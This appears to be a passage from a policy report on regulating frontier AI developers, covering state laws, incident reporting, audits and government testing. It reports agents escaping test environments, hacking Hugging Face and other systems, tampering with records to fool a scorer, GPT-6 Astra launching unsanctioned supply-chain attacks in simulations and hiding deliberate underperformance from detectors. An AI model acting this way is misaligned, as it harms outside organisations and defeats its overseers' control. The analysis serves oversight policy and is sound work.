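If compute is a poor proxy for danger, regulators could try to assess danger directly. The EU partly does this already. Its legal test is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and training compute above 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that they do. A developer can contest that presumption by arguing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but not by arguing that its safeguards make the model harmless. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using a list of criteria reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*. The list begins with parameters, training data and compute, which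 shows how hard it is to avoid proxies.

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to go further and have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and keep it current. Such a definition would address distillation and reinforcement learning because it would apply regardless of how a model acquired its abilities. But regulators would have to answer the hardest scientific question before they could decide which companies the law covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that dangerous properties may emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure, and that experts still disagree about which properties matter. They also point out that if finding a dangerous ability brings a company under regulation, the company has a reason not to look for one. A capability test therefore works better for deciding what a covered company must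 do next than for deciding which companies to cover.

Officials can also decide case by case. A federal executive order set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models without a compute threshold. Crowell & Moring explain that the order left the director of the National Security Agency to determine which models the scheme covers. The advocacy group ARI wrote in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria. Such discretion never goes out of date and is hard to game, but it lets an official favour one company or punish another.

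### Regulating the company

Dean Ball, who later joined the White House science office, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan propose that rules cover companies instead of models. As an illustration, they suggest a law that would apply to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

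Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly argue that much of the danger comes from how a company behaves. Regulators approve each drug because a drug does not change once it has left the factory, but they supervise banks as a whole because a bank can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight by mismanaging something else. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks. Rules about individual models would miss several ways a developer could create danger. It might let a foreign state steal an algorithm that makes training far cheaper, or hire a saboteur to guard its safety systems. It might also own a highly capable agent that lacks secret information about pathogens and a weaker model that has it, and the two could be dangerous together even though neither is alone.

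Covering the company also avoids arguments about when a model is new. Developers constantly retrain, combine and adjust their models, and if each new model triggers a duty, lawyers will dispute which changes count as a new model. A covered company could instead report at regular intervals on everything it runs.

The state laws are a compromise between the two approaches. They use compute to identify developers and revenue to identify the large ones, and some of the duties they impose concern a company's internal governance. But California's safety frameworks still apply to "frontier models", and the cybersecurity item they must include concerns unreleased model weights (the parameters), with no mention of secret algorithms. The weaker model in the pathogen example would fall outside the framework.

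Revenue is also a worse measure than spending, because a laboratory with rich investors can train a frontier model before it sells anything. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, raised $1 billion in 2024 without a product. New York's original law would have covered such a company, because it defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on training frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes how the amendment replaced that test with the revenue test, which narrowed the group of developers with the fullest duties.

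Company A would find the $1 billion test hard to escape. If its 200,000 chips each cost $2 an hour to rent, they would cost about $3.5 billion a year in total. Using a little under 30% of their time for research would put the company over the threshold, even before counting salaries. It could try to divide the spending among subsidiaries, but Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and bank regulators have long treated companies under common control as one, and that with so few developers at the frontier, this would be easy to notice. The state laws already add up the revenue of affiliates. It is harder to decide how to treat a laboratory in which a technology giant holds a large minority stake, because the giant may not legally control it.

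The more serious weakness of a spending threshold is that companies that spend little may also come to pose a danger. If a cheap distilled model could help someone make a pathogen, a $1 billion threshold would miss its developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede this and say they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. California's legislature acknowledged the same problem in SB 53 and left it to future legislation. Spending is still a better guide than training compute to the dangers of a very large AI workforce, because nobody can run such a workforce cheaply.

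### The case for regulating use

Many critics reject all of these tests because they regulate AI before anyone has done anything harmful with it. These critics point out that fraud is already a crime, whether or not the fraudster used AI, and that medical, financial and transport regulators already know the harms in their own fields. They add that developers could experiment freely if the law covered only uses of AI. The British government took this position in a 2022 policy paper, which stated that "we should regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself". *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recounts how ChatGPT's arrival later that year raised doubts about whether this was enough. Britain set up a national institute to study the most advanced models. The government elected in 2024 promised to regulate the development of these models but had not done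 so when the three wrote their paper, which recommends a regulator for frontier development.

Use-based rules can also cover far more people than rules that apply only to certain developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan examine HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments from businesses using AI in decisions about jobs, loans and other services. It defined a decision so broadly that an employer advertising a vacancy on social media might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. A narrower definition creates a loophole, because a firm can have an employee approve whatever the AI recommends and then say that a person made the decision.

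In lending, hiring and medicine, most rules should still apply to how AI is used, because the harm depends on the setting and a competent regulator already exists. This argument fails for hidden aims and secret loyalties, which enter a model during training and which customers are unlikely to find. It also fails when Company A uses its own agents to design its next model, which is its most important use of them. A financial regulator would have authority if the agents traded shares, but no sector regulator is responsible for AI research.

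### Models that never leave the company

All three state laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. A developer must publish a report on a new frontier model before or when deploying it. If Company A keeps the model to itself, it never has to publish that report, even if it runs hundreds of thousands of worker-equivalents on the model. New York's original law came closer to covering this case, because its definition of "deploy" included using a model as well as supplying it. However, it exempted "training or developing the frontier model" and left unclear whether that exemption covered using one model to build its successor.

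Some rules partly close this gap. Large developers' safety frameworks must cover internal use, and New York and Illinois will forbid these developers to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. But these duties depend on revenue, so they don't apply to a company with no customers.

In the EU, coverage depends on whether the company places the model on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. If Company A intends to sell the model, the Commission considers that its duties begin with the main training run. If it does not, its duties are less certain. The Act's Recital 97 exempts purely internal use only if that use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A company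 might fail that condition if its agents write the software it sells, but might meet it if they only do research.

The table places Company A under each test while its newest model stays inside the company.

| Test | Company A sells older models for more than $500 million a year | Company A has no customers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Covered if it plans to sell the new model, otherwise arguable | Covered if it plans to sell the new model, otherwise probably not |
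| State laws: 10^26 operations | Covered | Covered |
| State laws: $500 million revenue | Covered | Not covered |
| State laws: public report on release | Not due for the new model | Not due |
| $1 billion research spending | Covered | Covered |
| Tested capability | Depends on the test and on who runs it | Depends on the test and on who runs it |
| Use | Covered only for regulated uses such as share trading | Covered only for regulated uses such as share trading |

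A legislature could close the gap by imposing duties once a company devotes a set amount of computing to running its own agents. Treating every internal use as a release would be unworkable, because developers run hundreds of experimental versions that do little and last a few days. At Company A, even 1% of the chips would support agents equivalent to about 4,320 workers, the size of a mid-sized public agency. The rule would have to add up the agents across all of a company's models, or Company A could divide the work among several models and keep each one under the limit.

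## How governments find out what developers have built

Even when a law covers Company A, officials may still not know what the company is doing. Its newest model runs on the company's servers, nobody outside has used it, and everyone who understands it works there. To tell whether any of the five dangers is getting closer, an overseer needs to know what the models can do, what the company uses them for internally, how it divides its computing power between training, customers and its own agents, how well it protects the models' parameters, what has gone wrong, and who can give the agents orders.

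California, New York and Illinois now have laws that require frontier developers to disclose some of this, but none requires them to disclose all of it.

| What the overseer needs to know | Duty that supplies it | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Published summary of risk assessments when a model is released | Unreleased models |
| Internal uses | Confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | What the agents do from day to day |
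| Compute allocation | None | All of it |
| Security | Description of cybersecurity practices in the safety framework | Whether the practices work |
| Incidents | Reports within 15 days or 72 hours | Anything outside a narrow definition |
| Who can command the systems | No direct duty, though New York and Illinois collect the names of large owners | Who can change or redirect the agents |

For a company with a large AI workforce, the most serious gap in disclosure is how it allocates its compute. If Company A raised the share of its chips running its own agents from 10% to 40% in one quarter, its internal AI workforce would grow from 43,200 to 172,800 worker-equivalents, and the three laws would not require it to tell anyone. OpenAI publishes figures on how much work its agents do, but it could stop at any time.

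### What companies must write down

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) relies mainly on a safety framework that each large developer writes for itself. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a model's abilities dangerous, its use of outside assessors, its protection of unreleased model weights, and the risk that a model it uses internally gets around oversight. The legislature does not set these thresholds. A developer must follow its own framework but may change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer could therefore respond to an alarming test result by raising the threshold, though it would have to justify the change publicly.

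The report that developers must produce when they release a new model mostly covers routine matters, such as the languages the model supports. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say to what extent outsiders took part in those assessments.

To learn about unreleased models, officials depend on confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, which large developers send every three months. In California a developer can choose another "reasonable schedule" and notify the state, but in New York and Illinois the state must agree to the change. The summaries cover "any assessment" the company has made, so their quality depends on how thoroughly the company assessed the risks.

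The summaries also cover only catastrophic risk, which the three laws define almost identically, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. It means a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. A chief executive who turned an obedient AI workforce against the state might meet none of these conditions, because his agents would be acting under his close direction. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. State officials would therefore learn little from these summaries about a power grab by a chief executive or by the federal government.

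New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows California's law but gives the work to a dedicated office that developers pay for. Large developers must register with the office, and privately held ones must name everyone who owns 5% or more. The Illinois General Assembly adopted a similar register. Such a register may list owners who have no access to the agents and leave out an engineer who owns no shares but can retrain them.

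| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
| Safety framework | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from concluding, or having good reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours from having good reason to believe it |
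| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million in the Senate's text |
| First annual summary of incidents | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

The fines are small for companies of this size. At $2 per chip per hour, Company A's 200,000 chips cost $9.6 million a day, so a $1 million fine equals two and a half hours of chip rental. California and New York require every frontier developer to report incidents, but they can fine only those with more than $500 million in revenue for failing to do so, which would exempt a laboratory with no customers from fines.

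### Whistleblowers

Employees can tell officials what the company leaves out. SB 53 forbids a developer to silence or punish a "covered employee" who reports a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate, but these protections do not cover a leak to a newspaper. If an employee shows in court that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation. Officers and directors see the complaints every quarter, except for complaints about themselves.

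The weak point is that the protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An accountant who notices that a tenth of the chips has gone to a project nobody will name would not be covered, and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a Senate draft from May, uses the same definition and adds the state's emergency agency to the bodies employees may report to.

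Even a generous definition would protect fewer people as agents replaced staff. If Company A needed only about 430 people and one in twenty worked on risk, the statute would protect about 22 potential witnesses to the work of 432,000 worker-equivalents, few enough that the chief executive would probably know them all.

### What counts as an incident

All three laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

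- somebody steals, alters or gains access to model weights without permission, and the result is death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and the result is death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

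Only the rule on deception can apply to a near miss. The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold because it counts serious harm to property as a serious incident, even if the damage is less than a billion dollars.

The laws' reporting deadlines also run from different points. California's 15 days start when a company discovers an incident, which gives a company that does not want to know a reason to delay concluding that one occurred. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can start before anyone at the company has reached that conclusion, once it has learned enough to reasonably believe one occurred.

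### The break-in at Hugging Face

While OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, agents running on them escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The dates below come mainly from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
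| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission and exchange notes on an improvised message board | One internal team at OpenAI sees such behaviour at about this time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity, and responders trace it to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff, who advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders find that someone has taken administrator control of an internal service | Incident responders, but the leaders of incident response do not grasp the importance of the message board |
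| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests | |
| 8–13 July | Agents get out again and break into Hugging Face | OpenAI does not know |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in | The public, but not who did it |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is affected | |
| 19 July | Another monitoring alert goes off at OpenAI | OpenAI's investigators |
| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
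| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role | The public |

At a security conference on 5 August, OpenAI described how it learned that it had attacked Hugging Face (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). It asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials and was told that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. Hugging Face had announced the attack four days before OpenAI worked out what had happened. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents also got into the accounts of a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and a user of another, unnamed service.

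OpenAI concedes that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". No single person seems to have had all the information. One team had seen agents using the message board in May, on-call staff saw it again in June, and incident responders found the compromised service in July. If a legal deadline depends on what "the developer" knows, a court will have to decide whether the term covers only its leaders or anyone who works there.

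A short reporting deadline helps only if it starts with the early signs of an incident. If all three laws had been in force and the discovery on 5 July had counted as an incident, New York and Illinois would have required a report by 8 July, the day the agents began the activity that led to the Hugging Face break-in. California would have required one by 20 July, a week after the break-in ended. If the deadlines had instead been counted from 20 July, when OpenAI realised what its agents had done, they would have been 23 July and 4 August, both after OpenAI's public statement on 21 July.

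It is doubtful whether the incident was reportable. Nobody was hurt and no catastrophe followed, so only the rule on deception could apply. The agents did try to tamper with the records of their own actions. But according to METR and the research group Redwood Research, cited in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), they were trying to make an automated scorer accept answers obtained by cheating. A company could argue that fooling a scorer is not the same as deceiving the developer, or that a hacking test is designed to provoke such behaviour. An official could reply that the test was meant to provoke attacks on practice targets, not on OpenAI's own records. Outsiders cannot use a public records request to check whether OpenAI filed a report, because California's act exempts incident reports from such requests.

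Most of what the public knows beyond OpenAI's own account comes from an investigation that OpenAI arranged. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on the company's premises. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data (METR, 2026). They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and state that OpenAI made no undisclosed redactions that mattered to their conclusions. None of the three state laws would have produced this much information, since none gives officials the right to enter the building and read transcripts.

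But OpenAI chose the investigators and decided what they could examine. Forlini reports that the company asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, although the behaviour had begun in May. OpenAI could also have refused to let them in, whereas aviation investigators do not need an airline's permission to investigate.

### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic had similar failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic disclosed the cases itself between 30 July and 9 September.

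The company judged that the models had been reckless and had discounted signs that the systems were real. It found no attempt at concealment, so the rule on deception would not apply. The break-ins also caused no deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage. An AI system could therefore break into four organisations without triggering an incident report under any of the three laws. OpenAI's agents came closer to meeting the definition because they tampered with records, but that makes little difference to an organisation that has been hacked.

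There may be many more such cases. The Decoder reports that in July METR urged companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies.

### Telling the government first

In December 2026 the government learned of a more serious discovery without any incident. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI disclosing that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government and consulted it closely on what to reveal and when. The government mentioned the discoveries in its own announcement on 2 December, before the companies confirmed them.

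None of the state laws would have required this. When researchers use a model to find a flaw, they have not lost control of the model, and the model has not deceived anyone. A careful company might mention the model's ability to help find such flaws in its next summary of internal risk, but that summary goes to a state emergency agency or a financial regulator, not to cryptographers.

Telling the government privately allowed the companies to give specialists details that would be dangerous in a public filing. The warning also gave network operators a reason to replace the vulnerable methods before attackers found the same flaws. But the statement withholds the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders can't check the companies' claim that they reported the flaws "promptly". A government that learns of a flaw before everyone else can also exploit it, and intelligence agencies have often kept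 flaws secret for that purpose. Secrecy also did not keep the public calm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets before officials and the companies coordinated their statements.

Anthropic had published an earlier discovery in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publication was reasonable, as secrecy was in December. But Anthropic decided which discovery the public could read about, and a company with worse judgement or a stronger motive to hide something would have had the same freedom.

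### How reporting fails

A late report can appear to be on time. The states' reporting forms must cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use, but the laws do not require them to cover when the company first noticed a sign of trouble. In OpenAI's case, 56 days passed between the first observed internet access on 26 May and the public statement on 21 July, but a report giving only the dates of the break-in would have shown a delay of about a week. The clearest sign that a report is late is that somebody else announces the problem first, as Hugging Face did, but nobody outside the company can do that when the damage stays inside it.

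Selective reports are easiest to spot when a second party publishes its own account. Forlini points out that Hugging Face's account contains code and evidence from its systems, while OpenAI's is almost all prose and omits the instructions it gave the agents. An overseer would want those instructions to see whether ordinary wording or something unusual produced the behaviour. Officials reading a company's summary of its internal risks have no second account to compare it with.

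All three laws also let companies black out parts of published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Companies must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. No clause in SB 53 allows the Office of Emergency Services to demand that text, though the attorney general could seek it in a lawsuit. Even the incident reports that state officials pass on to legislators may be redacted (CalMatters, 2025). It would be suspicious if a company redacted the same kind of result, such as tests of whether its models resist monitoring, in one document after another. But some secrecy is justified, since a full account of how agents escaped would help others repeat the escape.

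Too many reports can be as useless as too few. Suppose that California required companies to report every near miss, and that one in 10,000 of Company A's worker-equivalents produced one each day. The state would receive about 43 reports a day from that company alone. At four hours a report, reading them would take 22 full-time officials. Banking regulators already face this problem. American financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in 2023, often to protect themselves, and the Treasury bureau that receives them has only a few hundred employees. The signs of over-reporting are near-identical wording and a rising number of reports with no rise in investigations. The narrow definition of an incident protects the states from this, but it also excludes most of what went wrong in 2026.

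Even a single serious report can overwhelm a small agency. According to Forlini, the agents exchanged 70,000 messages. Someone who spent 30 seconds on each would need about 73 working days to read them, without looking at the agents' reasoning or the systems they entered. METR's investigators used roughly $400,000 worth of AI, at list prices and at OpenAI's expense, to get through their material. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a small part in the break-in, did much of the reading, and the investigators found that AI analysis had played down one plainly deceptive act. A state agency that had to borrow its AI from the company under investigation would face the same problem with less expertise.

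An agency that cannot understand the reports it receives will show this by asking no follow-up questions and publishing little more than a count. California's first test will be its annual summary of incidents, which the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists as first due on 1 January 2027. The summary must be anonymous and aggregated, and the law covers only a handful of companies, so it may have to be vague to avoid identifying any of them. If it records no incidents for 2026, the legislature will have reason to think that the definition of an incident is too narrow.

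### Company A's unreleased model

Suppose it is March 2027, and Company A earns more than $500 million a year from older models but uses its newest one only internally. In a quarterly summary, the company tells California that it has assessed the risk of this internal use and considers it low. Its published safety framework describes how it made that assessment, but the company does not have to file a report on the model itself.

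New York may not even receive the summary. The RAISE Act applies only to frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. If Company A trains and runs the new model in Texas and no one in New York uses it, the act doesn't cover that model, even if New Yorkers use the company's older models. SB 53 has no equivalent clause.

Now suppose the agents copy themselves to servers they have no permission to use, and staff notice and stop them two days later. If the agents did not try to hide and nobody was injured, the company does not have to report the incident. If the agents altered the records to conceal the copying, the company probably must report it, though its lawyers could argue that the risk of catastrophe had not materially increased. If the chief executive orders the engineers to make the agents obey only him, officials will find out only if an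 employee tells them.

With no customers, Company A would have to send officials only incident reports, and California could not fine it for withholding them. The whistleblower protections would still apply, but the company would not have to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

New York's office could ask for much more without a new statute, because the act allows it to consider further reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. It could require each large developer to report every quarter what share of its chips runs its own agents. It could also ask for the names of everyone able to retrain a model or switch off its monitoring. And it could require developers to keep a log of near misses that records the time of the first alert, which officials could inspect when something looked wrong instead of reading every entry. But the office would need new legislation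 to ask any of this about a model that Company A trains and runs entirely in other states.

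## Who tests and audits the most capable systems

Company A's reports to the state contain only what its staff noticed and decided to write down. To check them, an outsider has to examine the company's models or its conduct. A tester examines a model by giving it tasks and recording what it does. An auditor examines the company by reading logs, questioning staff and comparing what the staff did with what the law or the company's own safety framework required.

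Testing a model and auditing its developer uncover different failures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, states that OpenAI monitors every internal run in which Astra can use tools, and that the monitoring system alerts people who can stop the work. No test of Astra can show whether these claims are true. An auditor could pick a week at random, list the alerts and find out who answered them. A perfect test of the model would also have missed the mistake OpenAI's on-call staff made before the Hugging Face break-in, when they advised that a suspicious test did not need to be stopped.

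Auditors who never test the product can miss serious faults. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while TÜV Rheinland, the German firm that certified its quality controls, kept renewing the certificate. TÜV's inspectors looked at procedures and records, which PIP had tidied up for their visits, but did not analyse the gel.

A tester may want to know what a model can do or what it tends to do. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures ability. AISI built a practice network called Zero Energy that resembles a well-defended company's network and has no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke through it. A success like this proves a minimum level of skill, but a failure proves little, because the model may have had poor tools or been holding back. When OpenAI told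 Astra to underperform in tests, the model could do so without triggering the company's specialised detectors.

### Three kinds of examiner

Governments can employ testers directly. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the science and technology department, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. Government testers can draw on secret knowledge of weapons and hacking that no private firm has, and they do not depend on fees from developers. But both institutes rely on developers to give them access voluntarily, so a developer that dislikes one report can be slower to hand over its next model.

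Government testers are also a poor defence against their own government. A US president who wanted an AI workforce loyal to him could tell CAISI what to look for and what to ignore. He could not give such orders to Britain's AISI, so testing of American models by a foreign institute gives Americans some protection. But he could press the developers to stop cooperating with it.

Testing carries its own risks. AISI's *Incident Report* discloses that during a routine cybersecurity test, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute tests models with access to the open internet and some safety filters off, to learn the worst they can do. A government that orders more testing therefore needs rules for its testers.

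The second option is for a developer to hire an auditor, as companies do for their accounts. The auditor works inside the company and can see records that no government tester receives, but it has a reason to be lenient because it wants the developer to keep hiring it.

Governments can also license private verifiers. The government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private bodies to check for them, and each developer chooses one. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed such a market in 2023. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have had the attorney general license these bodies and given the developers they certified some protection in lawsuits. Verifiers could pay better than the civil service and change their methods faster than a legislature can. But licensed verifiers can miss serious problems, as TÜV Rheinland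 did when it certified a French company that was filling breast implants with industrial silicone. If developers can choose among several verifiers, the most lenient has an advantage, which only an agency that checks the verifiers' work and withdraws licences can offset.

| | Government testers | Auditors the developer hires | Licensed private verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Taxpayers | The developer | Usually the developer |
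| Who chooses the examiner | The government, but the developer decides whether to give access | The developer | The developer, from an official list |
| Best at finding | Dangerous abilities, especially in hacking and weapons | Broken or ignored procedures | Whatever the licence makes them look for |
| Weakest against | Officials who control the testers | A chief executive who controls the contract | Developers who shop for the easiest verifier |

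### What Washington has arranged

During 2026 the federal government first offered to examine models itself and later asked the companies to hire their own auditors. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary window for the government to review frontier models before release. The administration did not publish the framework that followed in August, so outsiders cannot tell what it says about which tests reviewers should run or which results should worry them. This also makes ARI's complaint about blocked releases hard to check.

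On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. The six are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which also build large models, are not among them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers that the accord expects of a company that trains and deploys frontier models:

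- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking into systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company acts on them

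Banks have long organised their risk controls in similar layers. The layers suit an AI developer because they give senior leaders several ways to learn of problems. An internal team of this kind at OpenAI might have connected the early signs of the Hugging Face break-in, which different groups of staff had seen separately.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The companies agreed to meet regularly to set common standards, and the accord acknowledges that lawmakers may eventually want to write the measures into law. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves.

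On 3 December, the White House published the accord's first deadlines, which the companies had agreed with its AI task force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former head of the US stock market regulator, chairs the task force. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company committed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to hold" a meeting of its independent board committee.

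These dates are in an odd order, because an auditor could start work a month before the company has finished the standards for the audit. The company writes those standards itself. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The published commitments leave out most of what makes audits effective in other industries. They do not require a developer to submit a model to the government, pass any test before releasing it, or share an auditor's findings outside the company. They set no penalty for missing a deadline or for dismissing an auditor who finds a problem. Some bills would require review before release.

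From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year. Refusing that audit would break the law, unlike dropping an auditor after signing the accord. But the requirement would not apply to Company A if it had no customers. And if the auditor's task is to check whether a company follows the safety framework it wrote for itself, a company that promises little will find it easy to pass.

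The delay also matters because agents are improving quickly, and mandatory audits start more than a year after the accord's first deadline. Until then, outsiders will be able to examine an American frontier developer only if it agrees.

### What the British test of GPT-6 Astra found

Real break-ins in 2026 prompted the year's most informative government test. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested whether the model would also attack outside systems when asked only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation.

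AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that this time the institute simulated everything, using other language models to play the computers, websites and people Astra dealt with, so Astra could not reach a real system. The testers also turned off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block forbidden activity, to see what the model would attempt without them.

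Each scenario gave Astra a difficult hacking exercise in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Astra could keep working on the exercise, give up, or attack software projects outside it. The testers counted how often it carried out a full supply-chain attack, which means compromising software that a target depends on. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, reports a corresponding rate of 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. GPT-5.5, an even older model, never completed an attack, but it was given a smaller set of tests.

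Clearer instructions greatly reduced attacks but did not eliminate them. The institute took the ten scenarios most likely to provoke an attack and told Astra more plainly that anything not listed was out of bounds. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs (52%) to 4 of 49 (8%). That failure rate is still too high for instructions to serve as a security measure.

Astra also often asked permission before attacking. The only reply was an automated message telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as consent even after noting that no person had written the message. Agents would get many automated replies in a company where one person supervises a thousand of them.

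AISI chose situations that resembled past failures and switched off a protection that customers cannot switch off, so the percentage does not describe how Astra behaves in ordinary use. AISI also counted completed attacks, so part of the gap between Astra and its predecessors may reflect greater skill rather than greater willingness. The institute's earlier results, which OpenAI had included in its system card, were lower. Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Across the two publications, the model's rate ranged from 0.4% to 52%, depending on the scenarios and the wording. Officials who are given a single percentage should therefore ask what instructions the model received.

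The results also differ from OpenAI's own. The company's system card describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In one OpenAI test, GPT-5.6 Sol followed improper instructions from a message board in 52% of runs and Astra in none. But in AISI's simulations, Astra attacked more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. Both sets of results can be right, since a model can improve on the failures its developer has studied while getting worse on one it has not. A reader who saw only OpenAI's tests, however, would have concluded that Astra was safer in every respect.

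### What a clean result proves

Testers usually hope to find nothing, and a result of nothing is easy to overrate. Suppose a tester runs Company A's new model 300 times and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)^300. At 95% confidence, the result rules out only those rates that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The highest rate still possible is therefore:

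(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

At that rate, a million uses would produce about 10,000 failures. After n runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. The table applies this rule to Company A, assuming that each of its 432,000 worker-equivalents completes one task a day and that each test run uses a million output tokens, which cost $40 at Anthropic's list price.

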